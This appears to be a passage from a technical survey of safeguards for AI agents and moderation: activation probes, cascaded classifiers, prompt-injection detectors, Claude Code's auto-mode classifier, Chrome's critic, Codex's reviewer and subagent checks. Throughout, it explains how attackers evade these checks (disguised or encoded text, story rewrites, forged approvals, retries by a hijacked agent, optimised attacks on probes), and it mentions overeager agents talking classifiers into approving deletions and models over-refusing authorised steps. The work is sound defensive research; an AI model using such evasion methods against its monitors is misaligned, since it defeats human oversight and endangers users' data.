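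They also combined the probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones, and calls Flash only for scores in between. Flash therefore cannot clear a prompt that the probe scored above the upper threshold. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and its errors were lowest when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. These two results presumably come from different settings, since sending 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

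Probes are now in commercial use. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. OpenAI added activation classifiers to two GPT-5.6 models in 2026. According to the system card, if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing the answer to the user until a separate check has made a decision. In higher-risk cases, a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and its context. In *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of a model with stronger cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI warns that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

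A developer needs a model's activations to build a probe, and companies that sell a model as an online service do not usually provide them. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because its learned weights are meaningless for another model's activations.

### A probe in front of Constitutional Classifiers

The latest version of Constitutional Classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' paper runs a probe first and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's, whereas the second stage in Claude Code replaces the first verdict. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

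If the first stage takes almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 classifier runs per conversation, against 0.43 for the earlier two-stage version. This roughly eightfold reduction again matches the measured one. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on a month of real traffic from December 2025, without letting its verdicts affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe had flagged.

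Paid testers also attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
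| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear, but the ranking by security is much less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the oldest version. The safest reading is that cutting compute 40-fold from the single classifier's level caused no visible loss of security. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort.

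### Getting past the first stage

An attacker needs a wrong "safe" verdict from only one of the two stages. If the first stage returns "safe", the second never runs. If the first stage flags the input, the second can still clear it. Text that causes an error in one stage of auto mode could easily cause one in the other, since both run the same model on the same prompt.

Suppose an attack makes the first stage miss 20% of the overeager actions it would otherwise flag, and leaves the second stage's error rate unchanged. The first stage's miss rate rises from 6.6% to 25%, and the whole pipeline's rises from 17% to 34%. Even with a perfect second stage, the pipeline would still miss 25% of overeager actions.

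When auto mode denies an action, it returns the reason to the agent and lets it look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. But a hijacked agent could also use these retries to keep attempting a dangerous action, until auto mode stops it after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, since a dangerous action that is clearly refused once may well be refused again.

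The simplest countermeasure is a more cautious threshold. In the cost example, suppose the filter flags 25% of harmless actions instead of 8.5%, and its miss rate falls from 6.6% to 2%. The total miss rate falls to about 13% if the second stage releases the same share as before. The average cost rises from 2.7 to 6 units, and wrong blocks could rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, though the newly flagged actions would probably be easier to clear. Lowering the filter's miss rate further would help little, because the second stage would still release 11% of the dangerous actions even if the filter missed none.

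An operator can also send a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second stage, and an attacker cannot predict which ones will be chosen. Reviewing 5% of them would add about 9,100 units to the 27,200 in the example, an increase of a third, and would lower the miss rate by at most a third of a percentage point. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a single attack, but it works much better against a trick that someone uses repeatedly. After 100 uses, the chance that at least one was sampled exceeds 99%, and if the second stage recognises it, the operator learns that the first stage misses the trick. The earlier uses will already have done their damage, so sampling is better suited to content moderation than to preventing the upload of a password file.

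The remaining option is a first stage that does not follow instructions, such as a topic classifier or a probe. It scores a sentence telling it to answer "safe" like any other text. This approach is less flexible, since a trained filter may need retraining when the policy changes. A small filter also cannot determine whether a user's request authorises a particular deletion, so it is better suited to recognising dangerous subjects than to judging consent.

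A filter that is immune to instructions still gives only partial protection, because an attacker can disguise a request without instructing the filter. Kramár and colleagues tested this by having another model rewrite each attack as a story in a single try. The better probe then missed 42.5% of the attacks, about twice as many as Flash. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

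## Screening untrusted text for injected instructions

An injection detector looks for planted instructions, whereas the filters described so far look for dangerous content or actions. In the upload example, the detector should flag the sentence in the project file that tells the reader to send off the passwords, before the agent proposes any command. It should let through an abusive forum post that contains no such instructions.

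A classifier trained to recognise harmful content can be poor at recognising injected instructions, and vice versa. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested two of Meta's classifiers. Llama Guard 3, trained to recognise harmful content, caught 30% of injections hidden in tool results. Prompt Guard 2 is trained to recognise injections and jailbreaks. Its larger version caught 16% of harmful requests, and its smaller version caught 8%.

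Plenty of harmless text also contains instructions. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message telling the reader to confirm something by entering a code from their inbox, which an agent could not ignore and still finish its task. A detector that flagged every instruction would also flag installation guides and many error messages. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore distinguishes text with no instructions, instructions that fit the user's task, and instructions that conflict with it. Only conflicting instructions should count as injections, but recognising them requires knowing the task, and most small detectors receive only the text.

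### Normalising and scanning

An attacker can disguise words so that a language model can still interpret them but a detector does not recognise them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes 405 such attacks in its test set. Some swap letters for digits or for look-alikes from another alphabet, and others insert characters that take up no space on screen. An attacker can also encode a whole passage, for instance in base64, which represents data as letters and digits.

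Normalisation reverses these disguises before the scan by deleting invisible characters, converting variant letters to standard ones and decoding any encoding the program recognises. Unicode's standard compatibility normalisation turns full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones, but it leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because that is a different letter from the Latin "a". Converting it requires a separate table of look-alikes, and applying that table to genuine Russian text would garble it. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses, for example in Persian spelling. It is therefore safer to scan both the original text and a normalised copy, and to give the agent the original.

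Normalisation cannot undo a translation. Li and colleagues translated harmful requests into Chinese and tested six model-based judges on them. Each judge missed 8–14% of the requests it had flagged in English. That test concerned content moderation, but an injection detector trained mostly on English could have the same weakness.

Formatting can also cause false positives. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that a detector called PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless project description files, and that removing their tables, badges and links reduced this to 5.6%. However, a web page can hide an injection in its markup, so the detector has to scan any markup the agent will read.

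Small detectors read only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Some ignore everything past that limit, so an attacker can put the injection further down. Prompt Guard 2 splits long texts into segments of 512 tokens and uses the highest score. This covers the whole text, but each extra segment is another chance for a false alarm. If each segment of a harmless text independently triggers one with probability *f*, a text of *n* segments triggers at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 0.1%, a harmless text of 200 segments, or about 100,000 tokens, has an 18% chance of triggering a false alarm.

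Results on long documents can be much worse. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses tasks such as paper review and CV screening, Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of injections but flagged 41–95% of harmless documents. Two other detectors flagged nothing, so they missed every injection.

### What to do with flagged text

Because injections are rare, most flags will be false alarms, as they are for the action classifier. If one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 70% of injections and flags 1% of harmless results, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be correct. The response to a flag therefore has to be acceptable even when the text is harmless.

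The mildest response to a suspected injection is to warn the agent. Anthropic's probe in auto mode scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and follow the user's request. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still has the text, though it may become reluctant to follow legitimate instructions. Dhouib and colleagues saw a severe form of this in models trained to resist injections. One stopped halfway through an authorised password change and asked the user for a code that it could have looked up itself. A warning also protects the least when the detector is right, because the agent still reads the injection and may obey it. The action classifier then has to catch the resulting command. A later section covers this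 combination.

Chrome's detector has more control over the agent. It checks every page the browser agent sees and, according to Parker, prevents actions based on content it classifies as deliberately targeting the model. The check runs while the planner is working, so it need not add much delay. After a false alarm, the agent can still read the page but cannot act on it, so a shopping task might stall at a harmless product review. When the detector is right, it blocks the action even if the planner follows the injection. Neither Anthropic nor Parker gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

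A system could also delete only the flagged passage and keep the rest of the text. But many detectors return a single score for the whole input or a long segment, so the system first has to find where the injection begins and ends. If it cuts too little, part of the injection remains. If the flagged passage was harmless, the agent may work from a file with a missing line without detecting the gap.

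The most drastic response is to withhold the entire text, perhaps leaving a notice in its place. According to Liu, agent toolkits usually do this, including LlamaFirewall, the Meta toolkit that contains Prompt Guard 2. These toolkits drop the flagged tool result or stop the task and ask a person. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a message confirming the update, and PIGuard gives it the maximum injection score. If the message is withheld, the agent cannot tell whether the change worked. An attacker can also use withholding to keep the agent from reading a file, by planting an obvious injection in it.

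If the action classifier also reads tool results, as the Codex reviewer does, the detector must protect both the agent and the classifier. Withholding a text keeps it from both models. A warning written for the agent helps the classifier only if the system copies it into the classifier's prompt.

In content moderation, where withholding the post is not an option, it is sensible to send a flagged post to a human moderator. A false alarm then takes up some of the moderator's time and delays the post.

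### How many injections detectors catch

Li and Huang of Nankai University and their colleagues compared large and small models on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents. Each case had a harmless counterpart with filler text in place of the attacker's instruction. The models had to decide whether a tool result contained an instruction meant to change the assistant's behaviour.

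The test included six large systems. Five were general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open model GLM. The sixth was Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for developer-defined questions and generates no text. All six caught 95–98% of the injections and flagged none of the harmless results. The 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% of the injections with a false-positive rate of 5%, and the 22-million-parameter version caught 11% with a false-positive rate of 4%.

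The Prompt Guard figures depend on an adjusted threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard would have caught nothing, because its median score for an injected result was 0.002. Li and colleagues therefore set a new threshold using the test's own harmless cases, aiming for 1% false positives. Many of those cases had identical scores, so the actual false-positive rate was higher. An operator would have to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic, and might get worse results.

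The large models raised no false alarms in 100 cases, but their true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 300 false alarms in 10,000 tool results. The injections also targeted the agent, and none was written to fool the detector. In the study's content-moderation test, the five language models took 4 to 24 seconds per decision, which would be a long wait for an agent that opens hundreds of files.

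Liu tested small detectors more broadly and got better results from Prompt Guard 2. He collected harmless tool results by replaying the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, then planted attacks in the same data. A third benchmark, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and code answers. The first two columns below use each detector's default threshold. The last three give the share of injections caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts.

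| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

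The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught 60.8% of injections on τ-bench but only 11% in the other study, although both used InjecAgent's attacks. The surrounding text and the selection of attacks differed, and small detectors seem very sensitive to both. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, was the best of Liu's fifteen detectors on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo.

Training on an attack did not help PIGuard detect it in a new setting. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside τ-bench tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, and a search of its main training sources found none of the benchmarks' attacks. Its developers had trained it on documents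 and tool responses with planted instructions. Operators should therefore prefer a detector trained on the kind of text it will scan, and should test it on that text.

Larger models are not always better either. Liu also gave two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool result. They caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs, which has 308 million parameters. Nobody has run the largest models on Liu's data, so the two studies do not show how much size helps.

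Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. BIPIA has a category of attacks that change how a model does its assigned task, for example by making it answer in code. An injected instruction to return "allow" is similar, because it changes a moderation model's answer to its assigned task. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 1% of this category, though its prompt was mainly about unwanted actions. Sheltron, a much smaller detector, caught 87%. An operator protecting a safety classifier should test for these attacks, because benchmarks like AgentDojo contain only attempts to trigger actions.

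### Over-defence

Over-defence is the tendency to flag harmless text because it resembles an attack. A detector that has learned to associate certain words with attacks may flag a developer's notes on prompt injection or a forum post asking why a chatbot ignored its instructions.

NotInject, a test set published with a detector called InjecGuard, measures how often detectors wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) describes its three sets of 113 prompts each, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results by the number of such words in each prompt.

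| Classifier | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | – | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One prompt is 0.88% of a set, so Qwen3Guard's increase is four prompts. Granite's increase, from 2 prompts to 12, is harder to attribute to chance. A perfect score means less if the classifier mainly detects harmful content, because it may pass these prompts without being able to recognise an injection.

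Shire and Kim found much higher false-positive rates using 872 harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They trained three detectors on ordinary attacks and harmless text. One scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, yet it flagged about a third of the security-related prompts. No detection threshold for any of the three gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts, and the lowest average false-positive rates ranged from 22.6% to 27.7%. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so ordinary traffic would trigger fewer.

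The usual remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that resemble injections to the training data. Shire and Kim found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as the added examples, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A detector can therefore pass a false-alarm test written by its developers and still flag harmless prompts from many real users.

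PIGuard had a similar problem. Its developers designed it to reduce over-defence, but it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, many of which contained nothing resembling an instruction. Its scores in Liu's tests were exactly the same as InjecGuard's. Low false-positive rates on ordinary prose also didn't guarantee low rates on tool results. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo results and 66.9% of τ-bench results. An operator can easily measure the false-positive rate on tool results before deployment, since the test requires only harmless tool results and no attacks.

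### Exposure and understanding

A large language model used as a detector can tell from context whether text discusses prompt injection or attempts it. But it has to read the suspect text, which may contain instructions aimed at the detector as well as the agent. Injecting a detector can do less damage than injecting an agent, because a detector has no tools and returns only a verdict, but a wrong verdict of "no injection" can still let the attack reach the agent.

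Crude commands have little effect on current models. In the content-moderation part of Li and colleagues' study, text telling a judge to ignore its instructions, or claiming that the request had a good purpose, overturned at most 6% of any system's blocks. Some judges changed their verdicts about that often when given the same input again. False evidence worked better in a test on phishing emails. Two forged approvals together reversed GPT-6 Astra's verdict on 33% of the emails it had flagged, compared with 8–11% for the GLM models. Phishing detection requires a judgment about the whole message, so these rates may not carry over to injection detection, but they show that a model can resist commands and still be misled by false evidence in the text.

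Small detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 do not follow instructions, but added text can still change their scores. When Li and colleagues added a sentence describing the content as a training example, Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, missed 62% of the phishing it had caught before. The same kind of sentence raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from about two-thirds to 100%, presumably because text that comments on itself resembles an attack. Prompt Guard 2 might well flag harmless text containing such a sentence too.

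The drawback of small detectors is their weaker understanding of text. One of Shire and Kim's caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in text about code. Giving a small detector the user's request may not help. When Liu did this with Sheltron, the share of AgentDojo injections it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the share of harmless τ-bench results it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so a detector trained with the user's request might do better. Small detectors are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which neither Liu nor Shire and Kim tested. Liu calls his detection rates upper bounds for this reason.

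### Rejecting only the attacks that would work

Rejecting every input that contains an injection can also block legitimate requests. A customer's email may contain an injection but still need an answer, and the model may be able to ignore the injection. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that rejects an input only if it contains an injection and the model is likely to follow it.

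BASIS uses a model's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the prompt. For the last token of the prompt, let *S*ᵢ be the weight on the operator's instructions and *S*d the weight on the untrusted data. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, BASIS computes

*ρ* = *S*ᵢ / (*S*ᵢ + *S*d)

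for every head. A low *ρ* means that the head is drawing mostly on the data. Two linear probes then read these ratios. The first estimates whether an injection is present, and the second, trained only on attacked inputs, estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input if both estimates exceed their thresholds. The model computes the attention weights anyway before it starts to answer, so no extra model call is necessary.

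Qin and colleagues tested this on six open models and four text tasks. The task closest to content moderation was sentiment classification, in which a model labels the attitude a text expresses. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with 500 attacks per prompt.

| | Basic prompt | Prompt with separate roles | Prompt with repeated task and safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model resisted unaided | 322 | 235 | 500 |
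| Resisted attacks rejected by the original Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks rejected by BASIS | 12.4% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Successful attacks that passed BASIS | 8 | 19 | 0 |

With the basic prompt, BASIS let the model finish about 282 tasks that a strict detector would have stopped, but it also let 8 attacks succeed. Across all models and tasks, it rejected 93.2% of the attacks that would have succeeded and 18.4% of those that would have failed. On translation, the hardest task, it rejected 30.7% of the attacks that would have failed. It rejected no clean inputs.

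An attacker who can see the probes' scores succeeds much more often. Qin and colleagues optimised 50 attacks to fool the second probe, and 12 (24%) succeeded despite BASIS. Ordinary attacks on the same task and prompt succeeded 0.6% of the time. Without BASIS, 45 of the 50 would have worked. Three other optimised attacks never succeeded in about 50 attempts each, though true success rates of up to 7% are still possible.

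Like the activation probes described earlier, BASIS needs access to the model's internals. It also predicts only the next response, but an agent may keep a tool result in its context for hours, and an injection that fails at first could still influence a later step. BASIS may better suit a moderation model, which returns one verdict per post and carries nothing over to the next. BASIS would let the model judge a post that contains a clumsy injection instead of rejecting the post or sending it to a person.

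## Leaving untrusted sources out of the classifier's input

Source removal leaves out all text from a given source, hostile or not, so it doesn't rely on an injection detector, which sometimes misses hostile text. A planted sentence cannot change the verdict directly if the classifier never reads it. But the classifier also loses the source's harmless text, which may contain facts it needs.

### Auto mode's trimmed transcript

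The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because hostile text enters the session through them. It also removes the agent's own prose, including the descriptions attached to its tool calls, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An overeager agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing the prose also helps against injection, since an agent that has accepted a planted claim may repeat it in its own words.

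According to Anthropic's current documentation, the transcript also leaves out read-only lookups but includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This description covers the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. It may not apply to the many sessions in which Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.

In the upload example, the transcript would shrink like this:

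| Step in the session | In the classifier's prompt? |
|---|---|
| The developer asks why a test fails | Yes |
| The agent writes that it will look through the project | No |
| The agent opens the file with the planted sentence | No, as a read-only lookup |
| The file's contents come back | No |
| The agent explains that the passwords need checking | No |
| The agent proposes the upload command | Yes, as the action under review |

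The classifier receives only a question about a failing test and a command that sends a password file to an outside address. The address is not on the list of trusted domains, and the developer never mentioned an upload. Anthropic uses almost the same example and argues that such an upload goes against the user's intent regardless of what prompted it. The omitted file would explain why the agent proposed the command, but that should not change the verdict. According to Anthropic, sending secrets to an outside address is also one of the few actions the classifier should never approve, so a developer who wanted the upload would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

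This reasoning works because the upload is suspicious in itself. If the planted sentence had instead recommended installing a particular package to fix the test, the install command would have fit the developer's request, and the classifier might have allowed it. A reviewer that had read the file could at least have traced the recommendation to it.

### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on this one. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing on the verdict. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

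The second result fits the classifier's tendency to infer more consent from users' messages than they gave. Without those messages, the classifier cannot make this error, but it also cannot recognise real consent.

Anthropic published no figures for these variants. The differences between them could be small, and the published test set has 52 overeager actions, so a single case changes the miss rate by almost 2 percentage points. The comparison suggests that removing tool results does not make the classifier worse at catching an overeager agent, but it involved no attacker, so it did not test the security benefit. The case for that benefit is that the classifier cannot follow instructions in text it does not receive.

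### Chrome's critic and Codex's reviewer

Chrome applies the same idea to web pages. Parker explains that its User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, mainly checks whether the browser agent's actions serve the user's stated goal. If a hostile product review steers a T-shirt purchase towards an unrelated payment site, the critic can reject that step based on its metadata, without reading the review. It then sends feedback to the planner, which can form a new plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

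The design draws on the dual-LLM pattern, in which a model with access to tools never reads untrusted text and a second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. Chrome also keeps web content away from the functions that decide which sites the agent may read or act on. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects. He gives no error rates. The approach probably works better for visits to new sites than for clicks, because a site's address is informative by itself, while the effect of clicking a button depends on the page, and a hostile site can choose the button's label.

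Codex takes the opposite approach. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can also run read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does. OpenAI leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. In the upload example, this reviewer might read the planted sentence. It could then trace the idea to a file rather than the developer, but the sentence could also mislead it.

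The argument for letting the classifier read more is that many decisions depend on context. Deleting a remote folder is harmless if an earlier listing showed that it was empty. Context can also determine what a user has consented to. If the agent asks in prose whether it may overwrite a branch and the user answers "yes", Codex's reviewer can read the question, but auto mode's classifier reads only the answer. Claude Code's documentation therefore tells users to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. A message that permits force-pushing without naming the branch does not lift the block.

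Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It caught 99.3% of injections, but only 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers consider most of the extra misses too minor to block. Anthropic used different test sets, so comparing the results doesn't show which input is better. A third party compared the two products under attack, but they differ in their models and much else besides the reviewer's input.

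Leaving out untrusted sources seems the better default when the danger is visible in the proposed action, as it is in the upload. Cases are harder when the danger depends on something outside the command.

### What the classifier can no longer check

For example, the classifier may be unable to tell where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that ID by querying the cluster or made it up. The query's output would show which, but auto mode has removed it from the classifier's input. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. The classifier can still be strict about any target the user did not name, but it will then block some correct cancellations.

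Variables in shell commands cause a similar problem. A command can delete a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and if the variable was set outside the transcript, the classifier cannot identify the folder. By default it blocks forced deletions of this kind. The block clears once the user names the exact path, or once the agent writes the path into the command and tries again. The retry takes a little time, but it puts the missing path in the classifier's input.

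Scripts are the most serious case. The classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text is part of a tool call, but a script that was already in the project appears only as a name. Even if the agent opens that script first, the contents come back as a tool result, which auto mode drops. One test task in *Shall We Approve?* used a project with a dependency-checking script that also read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers. If the upload in the running example were inside such a script, the classifier would read only a command to check the dependencies.

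Removing the agent's prose may also remove evidence of a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. Anthropic leaves such cases to separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning. It considers the two methods complementary because an agent that hides its intentions can still propose an action that breaks a rule.

### Hostile text that still reaches the classifier

Removing untrusted sources blocks the direct route from a poisoned file to the classifier, but the agent has still read the file, and it writes the tool calls the classifier sees. An attacker who controls the agent can influence the web address it contacts, the name of a file it creates or a comment inside a script. Auto mode removes the agent's description of a command but has to keep the command itself. This indirect route is harder to use, since the hostile text has to survive the agent's rewriting and the command still has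 to look acceptable.

An operator could remove the arguments too. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes narrow checkers that each receive only the part of a session their task requires. The checker for injected instructions receives recent tool results and the user's latest message. A separate checker for unintended tool calls receives the earlier session and the proposed calls, but its prompt omits the current arguments from the field for those calls. It can therefore judge whether sending a message fits the user's task, but not whether the recipient is correct. Omitting the arguments would be a bad choice for the upload, because the file and the destination are what make the command dangerous.

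Fixed rules can check some arguments instead, and text on a page cannot override these rules. For example, a web address can carry private data in its text, so a rule in Chrome restricts the addresses its model generates to known, public ones.

Trusted sources can also contain untrusted text. Source removal sorts text by who sent it to the agent, and the sender may not have written it. For example, if a developer pastes an email or an error log into the chat, it becomes part of a user message, and auto mode keeps it in the classifier's input.

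Anthropic notes that an instruction in a project's CLAUDE.md, such as never to force-push, guides both the agent and the classifier. The file may come with a repository that somebody else wrote, so it can also bring untrusted text into the classifier's input. The classifier ignores its own settings when they are stored inside the project, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply rules that allow its own attacks, but it still reads CLAUDE.md. An operator who works with unfamiliar repositories should therefore read that file before starting the agent.

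The user's messages can also disappear from the classifier's input. If a developer tells the agent not to push any changes, the classifier rereads that message each time it checks an action and treats it as a reason to block pushes. But if a long session exceeds the model's context limit, Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

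### Handoffs between agents

A coding agent can pass part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a classifier that trusts user messages would trust text that a model wrote. If the planted sentence led the main agent to start a subagent and tell it to upload the passwords, the upload would look authorised to a classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation.

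Claude Code checks subagents at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reviews the task description. At this point the instruction is still a tool call by the main agent, and the classifier can compare it with what the developer actually wrote. It can refuse the handoff. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would let handoffs skip this check.
2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same exemptions and reviews as the main agent's.
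3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its final report, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read an injection along the way. If the classifier flags either, the main agent still gets the report, with a security warning at the top.

The first check works best when the instruction is specific. An instruction to upload a password file is easy to recognise as something the developer never requested. A broad instruction, such as one to follow a set-up guide, sounds harmless but could appear to authorise almost anything once the subagent has read the guide.

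The third check is an exception to source removal because the classifier reads the subagent's final report, which hostile text may have influenced. It must read the report to warn the main agent about any injection the report passes on. If the classifier misses an injection, the main agent gets no warning, but the damage is limited because the classifier still reviews the main agent's later actions. For those reviews, auto mode removes the subagent's report from the classifier's input because it is a tool result.

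Before Claude Code delivers a message from one agent to another, it also has the classifier review the message. This closes a similar gap, because a hijacked agent could otherwise pass instructions to an agent that is already running.

### Supplying checked facts

Often the classifier needs only one small fact from a long text, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work. A trusted program can look up that fact and add it to the prompt without including the raw text.

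Before running a command that would discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code runs git's status check itself and reports to the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files (new files that git is not yet recording). It reports untracked files even if the repository's settings hide them, because otherwise whoever wrote those settings could make a destructive command look harmless.

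Auto mode also checks whether a push or pull request would send code to a public, private or trusted repository, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Anthropic added repository visibility, git state and rules on handling data after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the added facts about the repository.

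The classifier can't use facts that appear only in sources it doesn't read. For example, if the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the classifier reads the lookup command but not the result. According to Anthropic, the classifier then assumes the repository is private unless its name and host suggest otherwise or the user has said it is public. This avoids many needless blocks, but the rules allow confidential material to be sent to private repositories, so a wrong assumption could let a leak through.

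Companies can attach notes with their own facts for the classifier through hooks, which are small programs that Claude Code runs at set points, such as after a tool call. Anthropic's example is a note that a query ran on a staging database (a copy for testing), not the production one. Claude Code limits the notes for each tool call to 2,000 characters, and the classifier normally treats them as unverified. If a note includes a claim that the user approved something, the classifier checks it against the user's own messages. The classifier can place more trust in an application that embeds Claude Code, and may accept a user statement that the application passes on.

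Anthropic warns developers against copying tool output or other people's text into these notes. A hook that pastes in the first lines of a web page would put untrusted text back into the classifier's input. Limiting the notes to a fixed set of values, such as "staging" or "production", is much safer because an attacker cannot write a sentence into them.

### Reporting a command's effects

A status check cannot reveal what an unfamiliar script will do. CAPER, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, finds out by running the command before anyone approves it. It works in five steps:

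1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system to open files, start processes or connect to a server. It holds back the command's output from the agent.
3. It reduces this record to a short effects report.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the report along with the command, the user's task and the earlier conversation, and allows or blocks the command.
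5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. If a process read certain files before it sent or printed something, the report lists those files as possible sources of that data. It gives only the type of a password, never the value. It also gives the number of events left out, so the approver can tell when the report is incomplete.

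The report on the dependency script showed that the program had read the password file and then tried to reach outside servers. The connections failed because the container had no network. The approver blocked the command because neither action belongs in a dependency check. CAPER had reduced 165 KB of recorded system calls to 3.4 KB. Across a larger set of tasks, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.

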